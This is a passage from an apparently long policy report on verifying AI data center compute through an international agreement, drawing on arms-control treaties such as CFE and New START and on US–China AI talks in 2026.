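Different readers also need different parts of the list. Every member government needs the location, operator, power and computing capacity of each site. Only inspectors need the floor plans, and only the neutral body needs complete files of serial numbers. Restricting access in this way would limit the damage from a leak, since a full set of plans for the example state's 200 sites would be very useful to a saboteur. The restrictions should make an exception for evidence of a violation, which an inspecting state must be able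 to show to the other members.

The CFE Treaty also gave states a say in who inspected them. Each state could propose up to 400 inspectors, and any other state could have names removed from the list without giving a reason. A compute agreement could copy this rule and let companies ask their government to object to anyone who had recently worked for a competitor. It should also guarantee each state a minimum number of accepted inspectors, so that no government could strike every name from a list.

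### Getting access to private property

A government that signs a treaty can order its own army to open a base to inspectors, but most large AI data centers belong to companies, which are not parties to the treaty.

Arms control has included private plants before. Under the INF Treaty, Soviet monitors watched the gates of a rocket plant in Magna, Utah, owned by the contractor Hercules. START named a plant run by another contractor, Thiokol, as the American site open to continuous monitoring. The treaties bound the US government, which had to ensure that the companies cooperated. A ratified treaty has the force of federal law in the United States, but the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches still applies. Missile makers depended on government orders, so officials could make access a condition of their contracts. Officials would have less influence over a cloud company with mostly private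 customers.

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a closer model because it regulates civilian industry extensively. Companies that make or use certain chemicals above set quantities report to a national authority. The government then sends declarations to an international organisation, whose inspectors visit some of the plants. Each member has to pass domestic laws to implement the treaty. Under the American law of 1998, officials first ask the owner for consent to an inspection. If the owner refuses, they need an administrative warrant for a routine inspection and a criminal warrant, based on probable cause, for a challenge inspection. The law also protects companies' confidential business information from public release.

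To run a similar system for data centers, the example state would need a law requiring owners and operators to report what they have, with penalties for false reports. On the campus, the landlord can open the gate and the substation but not the tenants' locked halls, so the law would have to bind both landlord and tenants. It would also have to give foreign inspectors a right of entry, exempt their visits from export rules that restrict showing technology to foreigners, and exempt the reports from public information requests. Contracts with cloud customers would have to mention inspections, or an operator could be sued for letting inspectors near a customer's servers.

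Warrants could delay inspections. CFE inspectors normally reached a site within nine hours of naming it, and a company could use a court hearing to gain much more time. The state could instead license large data centers on the condition that operators accept inspections. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* suggests a similar incentive, letting companies buy large numbers of the newest chips only if they accept oversight. That would work well for companies that are still expanding, but less well for those that already have all the chips they want.

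Reporting rules also need a firm legal basis. When *Domestic frontier AI regulation* appeared, American companies had to report large data centers to the government under a 2023 executive order. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. A treaty partner would want reporting duties that a new president couldn't cancel on the first day in office.

Interruptions should cost companies little, though they may object to them. If inspectors took each of the 299 sampled servers out of service for an hour, A would lose 2,392 chip-hours, worth about $7,200 at an assumed rental price of $3 per hour. A leak would cost more, and a government that compels a company to admit foreign inspectors should expect to compensate it if the inspectors steal something.

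### An American data center in a third country

Under the CFE Treaty's rules for forces based abroad, the host state was the country where the forces were based, and the stationing state was the country they belonged to. If a site in Germany held only American tanks, for example, the United States took on the rights and duties of the inspected state there. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspection* notes that the United States could be inspected only in this way, since it had no territory in the treaty's area. An inspecting state had to notify the host and stationing states at the same time, and both normally provided escorts.

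Suppose an American company runs a 100-megawatt data center in a third country that has joined the agreement. Under the CFE rules, the United States would be responsible for the chips, and the host government would help inspectors reach the site. This division works fairly well because American authorities can demand records from the company's headquarters, but only the host can order the gate opened or cut the power.

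The comparison fails when it comes to command, because the American government commands its tanks abroad but not an American company's data centers there. Ownership of a data center may also be mixed. For example, a local firm may own the building and an American company the chips, while a French company rents most of the chips. The agreement would need one rule for deciding which country is the stationing state. The operator's nationality is the best choice, for the same reason that operators should define separate entries on a shared campus. That nationality should depend on who really controls the operator, so that a company can't escape the rule by setting up a local subsidiary.

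When an American company owns a data center abroad, both governments should list the site, but only one should count it toward a cap. Counting it toward the American total is probably better, provided that any change of control triggers an immediate notification and moves the chips to the host's total. Without that rule, the host could seize the chips and gain capacity that its own total didn't show. Counting the site toward the host's total from the start would let American companies get around an American cap by building abroad.

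One CFE rule would send inspectors to the wrong places if a compute agreement copied it. The treaty capped a stationing state's share of the inspections in a host country at its share of the objects of verification there. Under that rule, if a host had 60 small data centers of its own and 20 large American ones, at most three of 12 yearly inspections could go to the American sites, even if they held nine tenths of the chips. A compute agreement should instead allocate inspections in proportion to computing capacity.

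Under the CFE Treaty, if a state used a building in another country by agreement, inspectors could enter only when that state's representative was with the escorts. The treaty required such a state to have a liaison officer available at the inspectors' point of entry. A similar rule for data centers would need a deadline, after which the inspection should go ahead without the representative.

None of this works if the host country has stayed outside the agreement, because the United States can't give foreign inspectors the right to enter another country. But it can control where American chips go, and could allow exports of large numbers of them only to countries that had agreed in writing to let inspectors in.

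## How disputes were handled and how the exchanges broke down

Governments that have promised in writing to admit inspectors can still disagree about what they promised, or stop complying. Each of the five agreements had a standing body for discussing disagreements, but none had an effective way to keep a member complying if it wanted to stop.

### Commissions that needed everyone's consent

The CFE Treaty's Joint Consultative Group met in Vienna, with a representative from each member state. Any member could bring up a doubtful entry, an obstructed inspection or an unclear definition. The group decided by consensus, which the treaty defined as the absence of any objection, so a state accused of a violation could block a finding against itself. The group had no judges or inspectors of its own and could not impose penalties.

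The other bodies had the same weakness. START had the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission. New START had the Bilateral Consultative Commission, whose only members were the United States and Russia and which had to meet at least twice a year unless both agreed otherwise. All members of Open Skies sat on its commission, and all OSCE states sit on the forum that oversees the Vienna Document.

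Consensus was less of an obstacle in technical matters, where every side wanted the treaty to run smoothly. New START's commission could change the protocol without a formal amendment if the change didn't affect substantive rights or duties. The US State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty*, which covers 2024, mentions one such change, to the rule for deciding each year which missile tests the two sides would share data on. If a commission couldn't agree, the question stayed open, and each government decided for itself whether to put up with the problem, respond in kind or leave the treaty.

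### Where a site ends, and a surplus in plain view

One CFE dispute was about the meaning of "declared site". Under the treaty, a declared site included everything within its outer boundary. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Compliance with the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (2011), Belarus argued at a 2006 conference that the host state decided where the boundary was. On that reading, a host could draw its diagram around the barracks and leave out a workshop full of tanks inside the same fence. The United States pursued the matter "without effect", and in 2010 it still listed site access and site diagrams as its main complaint about Belarus.

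NATO states still made ten inspections in Belarus in 2010, five more than it had to accept. Belarus allowed the extra inspections if the inspecting country paid the whole cost. A compute agreement could likewise let a suspicious government pay for extra inspections without renegotiating the quota.

The boundary dispute could easily recur at the example campus. The state might submit a diagram that left out the warehouse across the road, where the tenants keep 1,200 or more spare chips. The agreement should apply the wider boundary until the commission settles the question, so that a state would gain nothing by prolonging the argument.

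Azerbaijan presented a different problem, because its own data showed the violation. Its declared holdings on 1 January 2010 exceeded its limits by over 160 tanks and about 140 artillery pieces, and the artillery surplus had grown by more than 20 pieces in a year. Azerbaijan said it could not carry out some duties while its conflict with Armenia over Nagorno-Karabakh was unresolved and foreign forces held part of its territory. Other states objected in Vienna, and Azerbaijan replied that it was entitled to import arms for its defence. The data exchange had worked as intended, but nobody could make Azerbaijan reduce its forces.

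Smaller excesses sometimes disappeared. In one part of the treaty's area, Ukraine's active units had 33 artillery pieces too many in January 2008, nine a year later and one in January 2010. The State Department certified 25 of the 30 members as compliant that year and did not withhold certification over minor technical problems. A compute commission would need similar tolerance. If a campus replaces 34 chips a day, its file of serial numbers will always contain mistakes, and a commission that debated every mistake would have no time to address a building missing from the declaration.

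### How each exchange stopped

| Date | Event | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| December 2007 | Russia stops implementing the CFE Treaty | NATO's enlargement and its members' failure to ratify an updated treaty |
| November 2011 | The United States and its NATO allies stop giving Russia CFE data | Russia's four years without data or inspections |
| March 2020 | The United States and Russia pause New START inspections | The COVID-19 pandemic |
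| November 2020 | The United States leaves Open Skies | Russian limits on flights |
| December 2021 | Russia leaves Open Skies | The American exit |
| August 2022 | Russia refuses to resume New START inspections | Sanctions that hindered its inspectors' travel |
| February 2023 | Russia suspends New START | American support for Ukraine |
| March and June 2023 | The United States withholds data, then notifications | Russia's own failure to supply them |
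| November 2023 | Russia leaves the CFE Treaty, and NATO members announce that they will suspend it | NATO's enlargement; Russia's exit |
| February 2026 | New START expires | The end of its only permitted extension |

The CFE Treaty was in trouble soon after its members signed it. Its ceilings applied to two groups of states, but one group, the Warsaw Pact, dissolved in 1991, and several of its former members later joined NATO. In 1999 the parties signed an updated version with limits for each country. NATO members refused to ratify it until Russian troops left Georgia and Moldova, so it never took effect.

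On 14 July 2007 Russia gave notice that it would suspend the CFE Treaty in 150 days. The treaty allowed withdrawal but had no rule on suspension, and the U.S. Department of State considered the step unjustified under international law. From 12 December 2007 Russia supplied no data under the treaty. By the end of November 2010 it had refused 90 inspections, although the treaty gave no right to refuse a visit to a declared site. NATO states kept giving Russia their data for almost four years. They also offered parallel steps, with progress on ratification in return for Russian withdrawals, but the two sides never agreed.

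The United States gave notice in May 2020 that it would leave Open Skies. It complained about the disputes over Kaliningrad and the Georgian border, and about Russia's refusal to allow a flight over a military exercise in 2019. Russia then asked the remaining members to promise not to pass images to the United States, and left after failing to get the assurances it wanted. The treaty still binds the other members.

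Ukraine invoked the Vienna Document in February 2022, about two weeks before Russia invaded, because Russia had massed troops nearby. The document lets a state worried about unusual military activity demand an explanation, which is due within 48 hours. Russia gave no answer and did not attend the meeting that Ukraine then called. Russia's silence was a warning, but other governments learned little from it that satellite images of the troops hadn't already shown.

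New START broke down in stages. Inspections stopped in 2020, but both sides kept sending data and notifications for almost three more years. President Putin announced that Russia was suspending the treaty on 21 February 2023, and Russia gave formal notice a week later. According to the *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty*, the United States stopped sending updated data from 1 March and notifications from 1 June, and described both steps as lawful countermeasures. The United States proposed an emergency meeting of the commission in March. Russia declined because it had suspended the treaty, so the commission could not meet when it was most needed.

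New START has no successor, and its expiry left Moscow and Washington without binding limits on their nuclear arsenals (Averre, *Trump's Nuclear Deal has a Three-Body Problem*, 2026). President Trump wants a new deal that includes China. China has less reason to accept limits because it has just over 600 warheads, while Russia and the United States are each thought to have more than 5,000 (AP, *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks*, 2026). The three presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their joint statement set out no steps toward limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

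### Bad design, lost interest or war

A compute agreement would need different lists and inspections if the treaties' lists and inspections had failed, but better lists would have made little difference if governments lost interest or went to war.

The CFE Treaty ended partly because its ceilings were badly designed. In 2010, Russia told other states that it would consider bringing the updated version into force but would not return to the old one, which suggests it objected more to the old limits than to declaring and inspecting sites. Negotiators had agreed on a fix for the ceilings by 1999, but the dispute over Georgia and Moldova kept it from taking effect, so conflict also contributed to the treaty's end. As algorithms improve, a cap on H100-equivalents could become just as outdated.

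Lost interest fits the American exit from Open Skies better. Several European members had the same complaints about Russian restrictions but stayed, because the flights were more useful to countries without large fleets of spy satellites. A state with much better intelligence than its partners gains less from a shared exchange, so it loses less by leaving. The same could happen with data centers if one side already knew most of the other's sites from satellite images and chip sales.

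Wider conflict is the most convincing explanation for the breakdown of New START's exchanges. Russia's main complaints were about the war in Ukraine, and it said it would keep to the numerical limits even without inspections. But conflict doesn't automatically end an exchange. Inspections continued for six years after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, and notifications continued for a year after it invaded the rest of Ukraine. The treaty itself later expired because its terms allowed no further extension.

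While the treaties were working, CFE members destroyed or converted more than 50,000 weapons and carried out more than 4,000 inspections, and Open Skies members flew more than 1,500 missions. Under New START, the United States and Russia made 328 inspections and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications, nearly six a day over 12 years. Each side was allowed 18 inspections a year, or 324 together over nine full years, so both governments used nearly their whole quota until the pandemic.

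These totals of activity show that rivals can follow detailed rules for years, including rules that bring foreign officers onto missile bases, but not whether inspectors would have found a well-hidden missile. They are also little help in judging how an agreement would survive a serious crisis between its main members. Anyone planning a list of data centers should expect the arrangement to end at some point and consider what would remain afterward.

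### What other states would still know

After Russia suspended the CFE Treaty, it still gave other governments some figures through separate arrangements. Its Vienna Document data for January 2009 showed more combat aircraft in its naval forces in Ukraine than a bilateral agreement permitted, but its data for the following year showed no such excess. Data from another yearly exchange, the Global Exchange of Military Information, indicated that Russia had moved considerable equipment into two breakaway regions of Georgia. Neither exchange came with the CFE Treaty's inspection rights, but together they let analysts track some of the information missing from the CFE lists.

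New START had fewer substitutes for declared data. By the end of 2024, after 22 months without Russian data, the State Department could still rule out a large violation but not a small one. Russia had last declared 1,549 warheads, one below the limit, and the department thought Russia might have slightly exceeded the limit during parts of 2024. Without declarations, American analysts had no baseline. They could no longer count the warheads on a chosen missile, and Russia no longer notified them when a missile went into storage or a submarine into long repairs, either of which would lower the count. Even if inspections and data exchanges had fully resumed, some uncertainty would have remained.

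A missile list stays useful much longer than a list of AI chips would, because a country's silos and submarines change slowly. If a country's chip capacity grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, the last list would cover 40 percent of it after one year, 16 percent after two and about 6 percent after three. Some parts of each entry would stay useful longer than others.

| Information | After one year without exchanges |
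|---|---|
| Location of large declared sites | Still reliable |
| IT power of those sites | Rough estimates from images |
| Number and type of chips | Out of date wherever the operator has replaced servers |
| Chips bought abroad | Known if the exporting country keeps good records |
| Chips made at home | Mostly unknown |
| Use of the chips | Unknown, unless someone inside reports it |

The fifth row matters more each year for China, which is building its own chip industry. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China had placed few orders for Nvidia's H200, the most advanced American chip it could buy under licence, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). American sales records therefore cover a smaller share of China's chips than they would if it bought most of them from Nvidia.

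A state that was close to its cap when the exchange stopped would cause the most suspicion, as Russia did. Suppose the cap were 3 million H100-equivalents and other states could estimate the total to within 10 percent without the list, which is optimistic. If they estimated 2.9 million, the true figure could be anywhere from 2.6 to 3.2 million, and they couldn't tell whether the state was complying. If they estimated 2 million, the state would clearly be below the cap. Negotiators could allow for this uncertainty by setting the cap somewhat below the level they fear.

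### Rules for suspending part of an agreement

Inspections stopped during the pandemic, but the data exchange continued. A compute agreement could allow for this by specifying which duties a state may suspend and for how long.

| Duty | May a state suspend it? | Permitted response |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections | Yes, for 90 days, in an emergency that it describes | Suspend the same number of inspections |
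| Floor plans and serial numbers | Yes, for 90 days | Withhold the same data |
| List of sites and notices of new capacity | Only by withdrawing from the agreement | Treat missing data as a violation |
| Commission meetings | Only by withdrawing from the agreement | Treat absence as a violation |

At the growth rate above, a list left without updates for 90 days would miss about 20 percent of capacity, so the basic list and notices of new capacity should continue during a suspension. An agreement could also require a state that suspends inspections to keep its meters and sealed cameras running, so that inspectors could check the period they missed when they returned.

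Such a table would help when a state has a real emergency or wants to protest without destroying the whole arrangement. It would also limit retaliation. When the United States withheld its own New START data, it gave Russia a reason to resume sharing its data, but Russia never did, and both sides ended up with less information. A government determined to stop may still ignore the table, since Russia suspended the CFE Treaty without any clause that allowed it. A clause allowing suspension might also make it look more respectable.

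Even during a full suspension, a state could deposit a digital fingerprint of its updated list with a neutral body every month. The fingerprint would reveal nothing at the time. If the exchange resumed, the state would have to produce lists that matched the fingerprints, so it could not rewrite its record of the missing period. The fingerprints wouldn't prove that the original lists were true.

When Russia suspended New START, it said it would still give notice of missile launches under a 1988 agreement with the United States. A channel for AI incidents should likewise have its own agreement, so that a dispute about inspections doesn't close it.

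### A commission for a technology that changes quickly

A compute commission would have more to decide than its predecessors. New chip models appear every year, and the commission would have to assign each one a value in H100-equivalents. It would also have to lower the power threshold as chips become more efficient. If chips improve as projected for Omaha, a threshold of ten megawatts today would have to fall to about 3.7 megawatts by 2028 to cover sites with the same computing capacity.

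Meeting twice a year and deciding by consensus would be too slow for changing the threshold, and would give each member a veto. A state with many five-megawatt sites would have good reason to object to a lower threshold. Majority voting is one remedy in a large agreement, but it would not work between two rivals. The Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, lets its members tighten controls on listed chemicals by a two-thirds vote, and the change then binds all of them.

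Automatic rules would work for any number of members. The threshold could fall each January by a formula based on the efficiency of the newest chips, unless the commission agreed on another figure. Members would then need consensus to stop an update, rather than to make one. A new chip model would count at the manufacturer's stated performance from its first delivery until the commission had tested it. The formula would need a lower limit to keep the list from eventually including small firms with a few servers. Changes to the cap itself, or to inspectors' rights, should still require a formal amendment, because governments are unlikely to let a technical body decide them.

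### Where US–China talks stand

Such a commission would matter most for the United States and China, which have begun to talk about AI. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry said on 24 September 2026 that the two countries had held a first AI dialogue during trade talks in the United States. Days later, after President Xi's visit to Washington, both governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official texts, which are almost identical, though the American one uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence".

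On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the planned dialogue to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He presented it as a way to avoid misunderstandings and did not suggest that the countries' interests would always coincide.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for more coordination on AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control. The next day Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this understanding,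 and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI, but WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details or timetable. It is unclear whether the dialogue held a separate session in November. The presidents were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

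Neither the US nor the Chinese government appears to have officially proposed that the two countries declare their data centers to each other. None of the published plans for the dialogue mentions site lists, chip counts or inspections. Meanwhile, on 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese customers' ability to rent advanced chips in data centers abroad, and Beijing objected. To enforce that rule, the US government will need to know more about who uses those data centers, but it has no reason to share the information with China.

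VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship can bear at present. In the same article, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says each government would first have to require its large AI companies to report serious incidents at home, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. An office that collected incident reports would already know many of the companies that a list of data centers would cover, and could later ask them for the location and power of each site.
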